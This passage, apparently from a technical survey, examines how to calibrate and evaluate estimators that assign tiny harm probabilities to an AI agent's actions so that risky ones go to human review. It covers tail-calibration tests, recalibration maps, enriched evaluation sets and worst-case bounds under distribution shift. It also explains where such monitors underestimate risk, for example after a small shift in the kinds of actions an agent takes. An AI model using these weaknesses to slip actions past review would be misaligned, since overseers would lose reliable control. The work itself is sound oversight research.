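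Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared images with similar confidence, meaning the probability the model gave its top-ranked class. They tested ResNet18 on a set that included toys, comic-book drawings and origami versions of familiar objects. Where the model's confidence was between 0.66 and 0.94, it exceeded accuracy by 0.04 for the most typical images and by 0.35 for the most atypical. A developer who looked only at confidence could not have told these cases apart. They also proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality for a simple logistic model with normally distributed inputs.

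These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and small. They also measure calibration on unusual inputs, not at tiny probabilities, since a confidence of 0.66 is far from one in a million. The effect of averaging does carry over to a harm estimator. The mean ECE of the five ResNet50 groups is 0.042, so ECE would nearly double, with no change to the model, if all the images in deployment resembled the most atypical fifth.

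### Tail calibration

Statisticians who forecast extreme weather have developed a direct test of tail calibration. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) covers forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Each forecast is a probability distribution over all possible amounts, so it gives a probability of exceeding any threshold t. For an agent, the quantity could be the dollar loss an action causes.

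Their test has two parts. The occurrence ratio compares how often the outcome exceeded the threshold with how often the forecasts implied that it would:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes above }t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding }t}$$

A ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low. The same calculation works for a harm that either happens or doesn't. When the true probability for routine actions is ten times the forecast, about 100 harms occur instead of the ten forecast, and the ratio is 10. When 25% of reviewed actions are harmful and the forecast was 20%, the ratio is 1.25.

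The ratio of actual to forecast harms shows the tenfold tail error only if the evaluator computes it for the routine actions alone. Over all 10 million actions, about 2,100 harms occur where the forecasts implied 2,010, a ratio of 1.04. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by the information available to the forecaster and repeating the test in each group.

The severity ratio measures whether outcomes above the threshold are as large as forecast. If an estimator predicts that half of losses above $10,000 will be below $20,000, then half of them should be. More generally, for every fraction u, the forecast gives an amount that a fraction u of the losses above the threshold should not exceed. The severity ratio is the actual fraction of those losses that do not exceed that amount. Forecasts are tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome, the occurrence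 ratio approaches 1 and the severity ratio approaches u for every u.

Neither part is enough alone. A forecast can have exactly the right distribution of losses above $10,000 and still be wrong by any factor about how often they occur, or it can predict the right number of such losses and badly underestimate their size.

A forecaster can pass a standard calibration check and still be miscalibrated in the tail. In one example from Allen and colleagues, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster picks at random between two wrong forecasts, one spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 2. A standard check takes the probability that each forecast gave to values up to the actual outcome, and tests whether these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are, because the two biases cancel exactly. But the true probability of exceeding 0.99 is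 0.01, while the forecasts give either 0.005 or 0.505, which average to about 25 times the true probability.

A stricter form of calibration, which requires outcomes to match the predicted frequencies for every distinct forecast, does imply tail calibration, but Allen and colleagues note that this form is hard to assess in practice.

Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper scoring rule and any margin, it is possible to construct a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is within that margin of the true distribution's score. So no proper scoring rule can be relied on to distinguish a true tail from a wrong one. The construction mixes a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose the true distribution is exponential with a mean of 1, and a forecaster mixes in one part in a million of an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The forecast and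 the true distribution are practically identical for ordinary values, but the forecast probability of exceeding 40 is almost 500 times the true one.

Allen and colleagues prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem. A collection sensitive enough to detect every tail that is too heavy would react too strongly to usefully rank two forecasts with imperfect tails.

The theorem is about distributions over a quantity, so a tenfold error in one fixed probability can still change some scores. At one in a million, that error raises the expected log loss for the affected actions by 0.000014. The increase shrinks in proportion to the probability, so at one in a billion it is only 0.000000014.

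### Forecasts of heavy rain in Europe

Allen and colleagues applied their test to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its weather model 51 times with slight variations. If none of the 51 runs exceeds a threshold, the raw forecast probability of exceeding it is zero.

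They compared the raw forecasts with a smoothed version and with two statistical corrections. Both corrections used 20 years of past forecasts to adjust the forecasts' centre and spread. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, and the other used a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which other researchers had proposed to improve forecasts of extremes. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past rainfall.

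Both corrections made the forecasts considerably more reliable overall. The logistic version scored about 1% better than the GEV version on the continuous ranked probability score, a common proper scoring rule for quantities. But its tail was much too light, so its forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable. A forecaster who chose by average score would have picked the version with the worse tail.

Allen and colleagues describe the GEV forecasts as tail calibrated, but the forecasts did not pass every statistical test. The p-value in each test is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts were calibrated. For the GEV forecasts, the p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. The GEV tail was still clearly better than those of the other three methods, whose p-values were practically zero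 at 10 and 15 mm. The tests also assume that the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

Even rain above 15 mm, the highest threshold, is far more common than the tail events that matter for an agent. It occurs in about one case in 200, which gives some 400 examples in the data. If an event occurred in one case in a million, a data set of this size would most likely contain no examples of it.

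More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models on UK wind speeds, and none was tail calibrated. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened overall calibration. A developer who trained a harm estimator this way might therefore see its average score get worse as its tail calibration improved.

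### Losses that measure the ratio

When the true probability is known, as in some controlled experiments, researchers can score an estimate by its ratio to the truth. The Itakura-Saito loss does this. For a true probability r and an estimate f, it is

$$\frac{r}{f}-\ln\frac{r}{f}-1$$

The loss is zero when the estimate is right, and it depends only on r/f, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss at one in a hundred as at one in a billion. The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has r/f = 10 and a loss of 6.70, while one ten times too high has r/f = 0.1 and a loss of 1.40. This suits cases where a missed harm is worse than an unnecessary review. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which some methods for estimating rare events return when they find no examples.

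Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to deal with such zeros and to let evaluators choose how much worse an underestimate should be. For a single probability it is

$$\int_r^f (t-r)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability at every value t between the truth and the estimate. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to distances at small values of t. A larger α increases the penalty for underestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the weight finite at t = 0. To combine probabilities of different sizes, Parulekar and Liu multiply each result by r^(α−2), which makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of f to r.

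With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss exactly, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary squared error, apart from a constant factor and the final weighting. At α = 1.5, the loss is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor, apart from a small distortion due to ε. The table compares three losses when the true probability is one in a million, using α = 1.5 and an ε of one in a billion for the Shifted-Power Bregman loss.

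| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura-Saito loss | Shifted-Power Bregman loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite | 59 |
| One in ten million | 0.8 × 10⁻¹² | 6.70 | 2.93 |
| One in 100,000 | 81 × 10⁻¹² | 1.40 | 2.96 |

The squared error of an estimate that is ten times too high is 81 times that of an estimate of zero. Under the other two losses, zero is by far the worst of the three estimates. The figure of 59 would be larger with a smaller ε. Parulekar and Liu tested values of ε across four orders of magnitude and found that their ranking of estimation methods was stable. The choice of α mattered more, because a method that tended to overestimate scored better than a more accurate one when underestimates were heavily penalized.

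All three losses need the true probability, which developers don't have for a deployed agent. They can replace r with the observed frequency of harm among actions with a given forecast, which makes r/f the occurrence ratio of Allen and colleagues. This ratio avoids the problem of tiny differences, but harms are still scarce. In 10,000 labelled routine actions, the forecasts imply 0.01 harms, so the ratio is zero if none occurs and 100 if one does. With a million labelled actions, developers would expect one harm if the forecast were right and ten if it were ten times too low. If they rejected the forecast after finding five or more harms, they would catch the tenfold error about 97% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

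## How a recalibration map is fitted, and what fixes its values at low probabilities

The developers in the running example fitted their recalibration map to actions with raw scores between 0.01 and 0.99, but they rely on it to assign a probability of one in a million to 9,990,000 actions a day. The map's output at such low probabilities depends on the family of functions they chose and on how precisely the labelled actions determine the map's slope.

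*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) describes recalibration as a regression problem. Developers choose a family of functions and pick the one that best predicts the labels from the raw scores. They use it to approximate the true calibration map, which gives the actual frequency of harm at each raw score. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that lowering the expected loss at a given score brings the fitted map closer to the true one at that score by the same amount. The result applies to each score separately, so a low loss at scores between 0.01 and 0.99 doesn't show whether the map is accurate at one in a million.

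In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) define the best possible map as the frequency of the event at each score that occurs in the data, and set it to zero at all other scores. The zero is a convention, since any other values there would be just as good by their measure.

### Four common maps

Let s be the raw score, written as a probability, and let z = ln(s/(1−s)) be its log-odds. Platt scaling sets the log-odds of harm to α + βz, and developers choose α and β to minimise the log loss on the labelled actions. Temperature scaling sets the log-odds to z/T, so there is only the temperature T to fit. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards one half. Beta calibration fits three numbers, again by log loss:

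$$\text{log-odds of harm}=a\ln s-b\ln(1-s)+c$$

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that this family contains the other two. If a = b, it reduces to Platt scaling, and if c = 0 as well, it reduces to temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase instead of a formula of this kind. Of all the staircases that never go down as the score rises, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled data. The algorithm sorts the labelled actions by raw score and starts with one step per action, at height 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Whenever a step is higher than the next one, it merges the two and sets the height of the merged step to the average outcome of the actions it covers. If the outcomes in order of score are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the fitted value is 0 for the lowest three actions, one third for the next three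 and 1 for the last.

| Map | Log-odds of harm | Numbers to fit | Below the lowest labelled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 | Straight line in log-odds, slope 1/T |
| Platt scaling | α + βz | 2 | Straight line in log-odds, slope β |
| Beta calibration | a ln s − b ln(1−s) + c | 3 | Almost straight line in log-odds, slope a |
| Isotonic regression | Staircase | Depends on the data | Constant, often zero |

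Beta calibration has a slope in z of a(1−s) + bs, which is practically equal to a when s is below 0.01. The extra parameter lets low scores have a different slope from high ones, but it doesn't add any bend below the observed score range.

Platt scaling behaves this way only if its input is the log-odds. Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number, and some developers apply it directly to a probability s between 0 and 1. The log-odds of harm are then α + βs, which approaches α as s approaches zero. With α = −4.6 and β = 9.2, for example, a raw score of one half stays at one half, but a raw score of one in a million becomes about one in a hundred. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this version cannot leave well-calibrated scores unchanged. Anyone relying on a "Platt-scaled" tail probability therefore needs to know which input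 the software used.

### Zeros and floors

An isotonic map returns zero below the observed score range unless the lowest-scoring labelled action is harmful. If about 1% of the labelled actions with scores near 0.01 are harmful, there is a 99% chance that the lowest one is harmless, and all the routine actions then get a probability of zero. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that developers commonly replace these zeros with a small constant ε. In the running example, ε would be the forecast for 99.9% of actions. An ε of one in ten thousand would fit the labelled data as well as an ε of one in a million.

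Sun and colleagues study a related method, which sorts the labelled cases into bins with equal numbers of cases and returns the observed frequency in each bin. Their analysis suggests a number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size, or about 22 for 10,000 labelled actions. If the labelled actions are spread evenly in log-odds and the raw scores are calibrated, about 1.2% of the actions in the lowest bin are harmful. Every routine action also falls in that bin, so the map would predict about 120,000 harms a day among them, while the isotonic map fitted to the same labels would predict none.

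Some safeguards against overconfidence also set a minimum forecast probability. *Classifier Calibration* describes averaging each output with a uniform forecast, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no event. Even a 1% weight on the uniform forecast prevents any probability from falling below 0.005.

### How much each labelled action counts

The three log-odds maps avoid both zeros and floors, but their values in the tail depend on a slope, and some labelled actions determine that slope far better than others. Let η be the log-odds that the map gives an action, p the corresponding probability, and y the outcome. The log loss for the action is

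$$\ln(1+e^{\eta})-y\eta$$

The loss has first derivative p − y and second derivative p(1 − p) with respect to η. The second derivative measures how sharply the loss rises as the line moves away from its best position, so it is the action's weight in the fit.

An action with a probability of one half has a weight of 0.25, and one with a probability of one in a million has a weight of about 0.000001. A million actions at one in a million therefore provide as much information about the line's height at that point as four actions at one half provide about its height at one half.

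For small p the weight nearly equals p, so the total weight of a group of rare cases is roughly the number of harms expected among them. Statistical theory for rare events also depends on the number of events. *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2023) lets the intercept fall without limit as the data grow, so the share of positive cases approaches zero, but still requires their number to keep growing. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) includes a simulation with a million cases and only two events, in which 110 of 1,000 attempts to resample the data and refit the model produced no estimate. A resample with neither event has no finite best fit, however many cases it contains.

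The weights also determine the variance of the fitted line. At a raw log-odds of z, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{W}+\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S}$$

W is the sum of the weights, z̄ is the weighted mean of the labelled log-odds, and S is the weighted sum of their squared distances from z̄. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the data.

Suppose the raw scores are already calibrated and the labelled actions are spread evenly in log-odds from −4.6 to 4.6, which covers raw scores from 0.01 to 0.99. The table shows the factor by which the 95% confidence interval for the odds extends above and below the estimate. The figures for 100 actions are rough because the approximation is poor in small samples.

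| Labelled actions | Factor at a score of 0.01 | Factor at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions would be enough for a set of about 100 actions, half of them harmful. The developers in the invented example have 10,000 labelled actions. Without a fitted line, they would have to label about 15 million routine actions to get an equally narrow interval for a harm rate of one in a million. The fitted line needs far fewer labels only because they assume it stays straight for another 9.2 units of log-odds, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

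### Small errors inside the range, large ones below it

In the next three examples, we ignore the difference in base rate between the labelled set and deployment, so a calibrated score of 0.01 also means a 1% chance of harm in deployment.

Suppose the fitted line is exactly right at 0.01 but its slope below that point is wrong by 0.25. A probability of one in a million is 9.2 log-odds units below 0.01, so the error there is 0.25 × 9.2 = 2.3, a factor of ten. With 100 labelled actions, the standard error of the slope is about 0.19, so an error of 0.25 would be unremarkable. With 10,000, it is about 0.019, so sampling noise would not plausibly cause an error that large. The true slope could still change by 0.25 below 0.01, and we could not detect the change from the labelled actions.

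The same effect occurs with temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter. At a raw log-odds of 2, temperatures of 1.5 and 1.6 give probabilities of 0.791 and 0.777, a difference that would affect few decisions. At a raw log-odds of −20.7, they give 1.0 and 2.4 in a million. With 1,000 labelled actions whose calibrated log-odds are spread as in the table, these temperatures are only about one standard error apart. Refitting the map on new labels could easily more than double the predicted number of unreviewed harms while barely changing the forecasts in the labelled range.

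The error in the third example is larger and harder to detect. Suppose the raw score correctly measures the risks it was built to recognise, but every action also has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing harm for a reason the score misses. For instance, a compromised tool might do damage whatever the agent asks of it. The true probability is then approximately the score plus 0.0001.

| Raw score | True probability | True probability divided by score |
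|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

At a score of 0.01, the background risk raises the frequency of harm from 1% to 1.01%. The standard error of an observed frequency near 1% is the square root of 0.0099/n, where n is the number of labelled actions at that score. About a million such actions are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.0001, and even then the background risk would be only one standard error away from zero. The developers have 10,000 labels in total. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration would all fit these data well but be wrong by a factor of about a hundred at a score of one in a million.

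Developers can easily find the same risk if they look among routine actions. In 50,000 labelled routine actions, it would cause about five harms, while the forecasts imply 0.05. Exposing it there would take a twentieth of the labels needed for it to shift the observed harm rate by one standard error at a forecast of 0.01.

### Evaluation sets enriched with harms

Developers raise the share of harms in their labelled data, as in the half-harmful set of the running example, because this gives each case more weight in the fit. An action with a two-in-a-million probability of harm in deployment has a probability of about 0.01 in a half-harmful set, which makes its weight about 5,000 times as large.

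The fitted map then returns probabilities that are correct for the labelled set and far too high for deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm for an action are the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such actions occur among harmful cases than among harmless ones. If enrichment changes only the base odds, a constant corrects it:

$$\ln\frac{p_d}{1-p_d}=\ln\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}+\ln\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}-\ln\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e}$$

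Here p_e and p_d are the probabilities for the same action in the evaluation set and in deployment, and π_e and π_d are the corresponding base rates. The formula assumes a pure label shift, so each class has the same distribution in the evaluation set as in deployment. In the running example, it gives the earlier constant of −8.5. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) uses a more general version, in which some harmless cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. Its assumptions include a correctly specified model.

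When the assumption holds, enrichment lets the developers fit the map to data at much lower probabilities. Suppose they drew 5,000 harmful actions at random from all the harms in deployment, and 5,000 harmless ones at random from everything else. If the forecasts are right, about 25 of the harmful actions and 4,996 of the harmless ones would be routine, so 0.5% of the labelled routine actions would be harmful. Subtracting 8.5 from the log-odds would turn 0.5% into the correct value, one in a million, with a standard error of about 20% of that value and no need for extrapolation.

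Those 25 harms would be hard to find because they would be scattered among about 25 million unreviewed actions, or two and a half days of traffic. Developers are more likely to collect harms where reviewers already look. If all 5,000 came from the reviewed actions, the set would contain no harmful routine actions, and the estimated risk of routine actions would be close to zero whatever the true risk. Staged harms cause the same problem if nobody thinks to stage the kind that occurs among routine actions. The correction also requires the deployment base rate, which can change after launch.

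### Experiments with undersampling and resampling

The simplest way to enrich a data set is undersampling, which keeps all the positive cases and a random fraction π₀ of the negative ones. The base-rate correction then adds ln π₀ to every log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) compared this correction with fitted maps in a simulation with known true probabilities.

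They generated cases from ten variables, with positive rates of about 0.2%, 2% and 11%. They fitted the maps on either 100,000 or a million cases, without undersampling. They specified the errors of four hypothetical classifiers rather than training real ones. One gave the exact probabilities for a balanced data set, one pushed those probabilities towards one half, one pushed them towards 0 and 1, and one added random noise to their log-odds. The table gives the root mean squared error on a million new cases, in ten-thousandths, for the rarest outcome and the larger fitting set. The average true probability on the same scale is 22.

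| Method | Exact | Pushed towards one half | Pushed towards 0 and 1 | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction alone | 0.00 | 14.41 | 88.13 | 6.20 |
| Platt scaling on the probability | 3.91 | 0.57 | 8.60 | 6.84 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.57 | 1.24 | 3.91 | 5.79 |
| Flexible curve on the log-odds | 0.58 | 1.69 | 3.68 | 5.79 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 6.89 |

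The correction is perfect when the classifier is exact but very poor when it has a systematic error, because adding a constant does not remove that error. When the classifier pushes its scores towards 0 and 1, the typical error is four times the average probability. Platt scaling on the raw probability does well only for the classifier that pushes its scores towards one half, because that classifier's error has exactly the shape the method assumes.

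Phelps and colleagues recommend the flexible curve, a generalised additive model, when developers have no specific reason to expect that shape. But the curve needs enough positive cases. With 100,000 cases for fitting, only about 220 of them positive, its error for the exact classifier was 4.50, compared with 1.77 for the straight line. They also tested the methods on real forest-type data, using a small neural network trained on undersampled cases. Total log loss on the test set was 493 for Platt scaling on the log-odds, 500 for the base-rate correction, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for Platt scaling on the raw probability.

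Most of these differences did not show up in the Brier score in the simulation. For the classifier that pushes scores towards one half, the best map and the base-rate correction both had a Brier score of 0.00213, although the correction's error was 25 times the best map's.

The simulation provides only indirect evidence about tail probabilities. Its lowest true probability is slightly above one in ten thousand, and errors in the smallest probabilities barely affect root mean squared error or the Brier score.

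In a companion paper, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) applied the base-rate correction to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They predicted human-caused wildfires in part of Alberta. Each training case covered a 10 km square for one day, and 0.06% of the cases contained a fire. They varied the share of negative cases kept, from 1% to 10%, and the number of variables each tree could consider at a split. Neither choice should affect the predicted number of fires if the correction works, but the highest predicted number was more than 40% above the lowest.

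A simulation in the same paper shows how the correction carries errors into the low probabilities. Two forests trained on the same data with different settings gave minimum predictions of 0.012 and 0.030 before correction, and 0.00036 and 0.00093 afterwards. The ratio stayed near 2.5 because adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies small probabilities by almost the same factor. A reader who saw only the corrected forecasts could not tell that the difference came from a routine software setting.

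*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* tests random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets, with ten random seeds for each combination. Average ECE was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 after SMOTE and 0.186 after undersampling. Fitting a recalibration map after SMOTE lowered ECE to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression. The earlier result that the base-rate correction fails after SMOTE comes from a separate comparison with gradient boosting, where ECE was 0.096 with the correction and 0.090 without it.

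The most extreme result comes from a data set with 34 positive cases out of 2,417, where undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this mainly to the tiny training set that remained, because a control model trained on a random sample of about 50 cases had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small sample from that of the wrong base rate. A model that learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every case would have an ECE of about 0.486 on these data.

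The good results on that data set are also weaker evidence than they look, because constant forecasts score well on it too. Platt scaling after SMOTE reached an ECE of 0.004, but forecasting zero for every case would score 0.014, and forecasting the base rate for every case would score almost zero. The experiments support refitting a map after resampling, but positive cases make up 1.4% of this data set, the lowest share in the study, so they don't test any forecast near one in a million.

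### When a straight line is justified

A straight line in log-odds can still be defended as a reasonable default. Some function has to cover the scores below the labelled range, and a line at least preserves the order of the actions and avoids both the zero that isotonic regression assigns and the 1.2% that binning assigns. Kängsepp and colleagues explain that a restrictive family of functions reduces overfitting but gives the wrong answer if the true map lies outside it. With few labelled harms, the restrictive family often does better, as the line did in the simulation with 220 positive cases.

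The line also has a theoretical justification. *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) relates it to linear discriminant analysis, which assumes normal distributions. If the scores of harmful and harmless actions both follow normal distributions with the same variance, the squared terms in the two densities cancel, and the log-odds of harm are exactly linear in the score. Sun and colleagues simulate such a case, with scores x centred on −2 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds of harm are 4x at every score, however extreme.

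The x² terms cancel only when the variances are equal. If the standard deviation of the harmful scores were 1.1 instead of 1, the log-odds would contain the term 0.087x². A straight line that matches the true log-odds curve in height and slope at x = 0 would omit this term, so its error in log-odds would grow with the square of the distance from x = 0. Where the line gives a probability of 0.01, the true probability is about 16% higher, and where it gives one in a million, the true probability is 3.6 times as high.

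*Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) calls normally distributed scores an unreasonable assumption for many classifiers that return probabilities between 0 and 1. Beta calibration replaces the normal distributions with beta distributions, which suit bounded scores better but lead to the same straight line in the tail. Converting scores to log-odds removes the bounds, but the converted scores may not be normal and the two variances may differ. Even a good fit to most of the scores would not show that the line is right at one in a million, because that depends on the few harmful actions with extremely low scores, like those the background risk adds in the earlier example.

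Developers can test the line with the labels they already have by fitting it only to scores above 0.1 and comparing its predictions with the observed frequencies at scores between 0.01 and 0.1. This extends the line by 2.4 units of log-odds, about a quarter of the distance from 0.01 to one in a million. A poor match would be a strong reason to distrust the line at lower scores, but a good match would support it only weakly, because the background risk changes the frequencies in the tested range by at most 1%.

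A better test is to label new actions at progressively lower scores. A thousand actions with scores near 0.001 should contain about one harm, and each tenfold drop in score means ten times as many labels are needed to expect one. A random sample of routine actions can reveal large underestimates with far fewer labels, as the 50,000 labels did for the background risk. If such a sample contains several harms, the developers should refit the map with the sample included, weighted for how its actions were chosen, because the labelled range then extends to the scores that most of the agent's actions receive.

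## How far a small shift multiplies a one-in-a-million probability

A forecast of one in a million can be correct at launch and far too low a week later, simply because the agent has started to take a few actions of a new kind. Suppose these make up a fraction e of the actions with a given forecast and cause harm at a rate q, while the others still cause harm at the old rate p. The overall rate is then

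$$(1-e)p+eq$$

If one routine action in a thousand is of the new kind and 1% of those cause harm, the harm rate rises from one in a million to eleven in a million. The same change among the reviewed actions would lower their rate from 0.2 to 0.1998, a relative change of 0.1%. In the running example, the agent would take 9,990 of the new actions a day, and they would cause about 100 harms on top of the usual ten. A developer who labelled 10,000 random routine actions would have about a 10% chance of finding any harm.

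Suppose an action causes harm with probability p, and a shift replaces a fraction e of actions with new ones that cause harm with probability q. When p is small, the overall rate of harm doubles once e reaches about p/q. If p is one in a million, replacing one action in 10,000 is enough when 1% of the new actions cause harm, and replacing one in a million is enough when all of them do. If p is 0.2, the new actions would have to make up a quarter of the total to double the rate, even if they always caused harm.

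A few new actions can make a forecast of a tiny probability far too low, but they can't make it much too high, because the rate would fall by only 0.1% even if those actions were perfectly safe.

All of this assumes the estimator gives the new actions the same forecast as the routine ones. If it instead gave the new actions a probability of 0.01, they would go to review and the forecast for the routine ones would stay correct.

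### Worst-case bounds

Developers rarely know e or q in advance. If they can put an upper limit on how much the deployment data differ from the evaluation data, they can calculate the highest harm rate consistent with that limit. That rate depends on how they measure the difference.

Let each type of case i specify an action, its context and whether harm followed. Among cases with a given forecast, Q_i is the share of type i in evaluation and P_i is its share in deployment. Three common distances are

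$$\text{total variation}=\frac12\sum_i\left|P_i-Q_i\right|$$

$$\text{chi-squared}=\sum_i\frac{(P_i-Q_i)^2}{Q_i}$$

$$\text{Kullback–Leibler}=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Total variation is the smallest share of the evaluation cases that someone would have to replace to obtain the deployment distribution. A chi-squared distance of 0.01 means, roughly, that a typical type of case has become 10% more or less common. The Kullback–Leibler distance is the average evidence per deployment case, in natural-log units, that the case came from deployment rather than evaluation. If it is 0.0001, 10,000 labelled cases provide one unit of evidence on average, which favours the right distribution by a factor of only 2.7, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly.

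Let r be the harm rate in deployment. No event can change in probability by more than the total variation d, so r is at most p + d. For the other two distances, the worst case makes every harmful case more common by the same factor, r/p, and every harmless case less common by the same factor, (1−r)/(1−p). Uneven changes within either group would increase the distance without adding any harms. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, derive this result for Kullback–Leibler and related distances. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, extend it to a wider family. The sums then have only two distinct terms:

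$$\text{chi-squared}=\frac{(r-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

$$\text{Kullback–Leibler}=r\ln\frac{r}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

For a chi-squared distance of δ, the highest possible rate is therefore

$$r=p+\sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler equation must be solved numerically. Its right-hand side is the extra log loss from forecasting p when the true frequency is r. Forecasting one in a million when the true frequency is ten in a million adds only 0.000014 to the log loss, so a shift with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.000014 is enough to cause this tenfold error.

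The table gives the largest factor by which the harm rate can rise.

| Rate in evaluation | Total variation 0.001 | Chi-squared 0.01 | Kullback–Leibler 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.20 | 1.028 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 11 | 2.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 | 101 | 38 |

The columns represent shifts of different sizes, so the useful comparison is between rows in the same column. Tail probabilities can change more in log-odds as well as in ratio. The chi-squared shift can raise the log-odds of a 0.2 probability by 0.23 and those of a one-in-a-million probability by 4.6. The absolute change is larger for the 0.2 probability, which can rise by 0.04, compared with only 0.0001 for the one-in-a-million probability.

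The table also assumes that each group of actions shifts by the same amount. A limit on the shift across all traffic constrains a small group much less. Only one action in a thousand goes to review, so a total variation of 0.001 over all traffic could make every reviewed action harmful. The harm rate among reviewed actions would rise from 0.2 to 1 with no change among the routine actions.

Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler distances become infinite if deployment contains any type of case that was absent from evaluation. A developer who assumes a finite limit on either therefore assumes that no such cases will appear, and the first use of a new tool would break that assumption. Total variation still gives a bound, but a loose one. If the new actions in the opening example were absent from evaluation, the total variation would be 0.001. The bound would then allow the probability to rise about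 a thousandfold, although it would actually rise elevenfold because 99% of the new actions are harmless.

### Worst cases further into the tail

Making the forecast smaller does little to reduce the worst case. With a Kullback–Leibler distance of 0.0001, a rate of one in a million can rise to 38 in a million, and a rate of one in a billion can still rise to 12 in a million. Making the forecast a thousand times smaller therefore reduces the worst case only by a factor of about three.

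Blanchet and Murthy study this effect for quantities such as the size of a loss. They start from extreme value theory, which fits standard families of distributions to the largest observed values to estimate the chance of even larger ones. They then ask how heavy a tail a distribution could have within a given distance of the fitted one.

Their main result uses the Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an order α of at least 1. Order 1 is the Kullback–Leibler distance, and order 2 is the natural log of one plus the chi-squared distance. Suppose the fitted probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−k). For any order above 1, Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst-case probability falls roughly in proportion to

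$$x^{-k(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

At order 2, the worst-case exponent is half the fitted one. If the fitted chance of exceeding a loss drops a hundredfold each time the loss grows tenfold, the worst-case chance drops only tenfold. The square root in the chi-squared bound has the same effect, because making a probability a hundred times smaller makes its worst case only about ten times smaller. A smaller permitted distance lowers the whole worst-case curve but doesn't change its exponent.

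The Kullback–Leibler distance gives an even heavier tail. If the fitted distribution has an exponential tail, every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood, however small, contains distributions whose tail falls no faster than 1/x, which makes the average loss infinite. If the fitted tail is already a power of x, the worst-case tail falls only logarithmically. Blanchet and Murthy regard calculations based on these worst cases as "neither useful nor interesting" and prefer orders above 1, which keep an exponential tail light.

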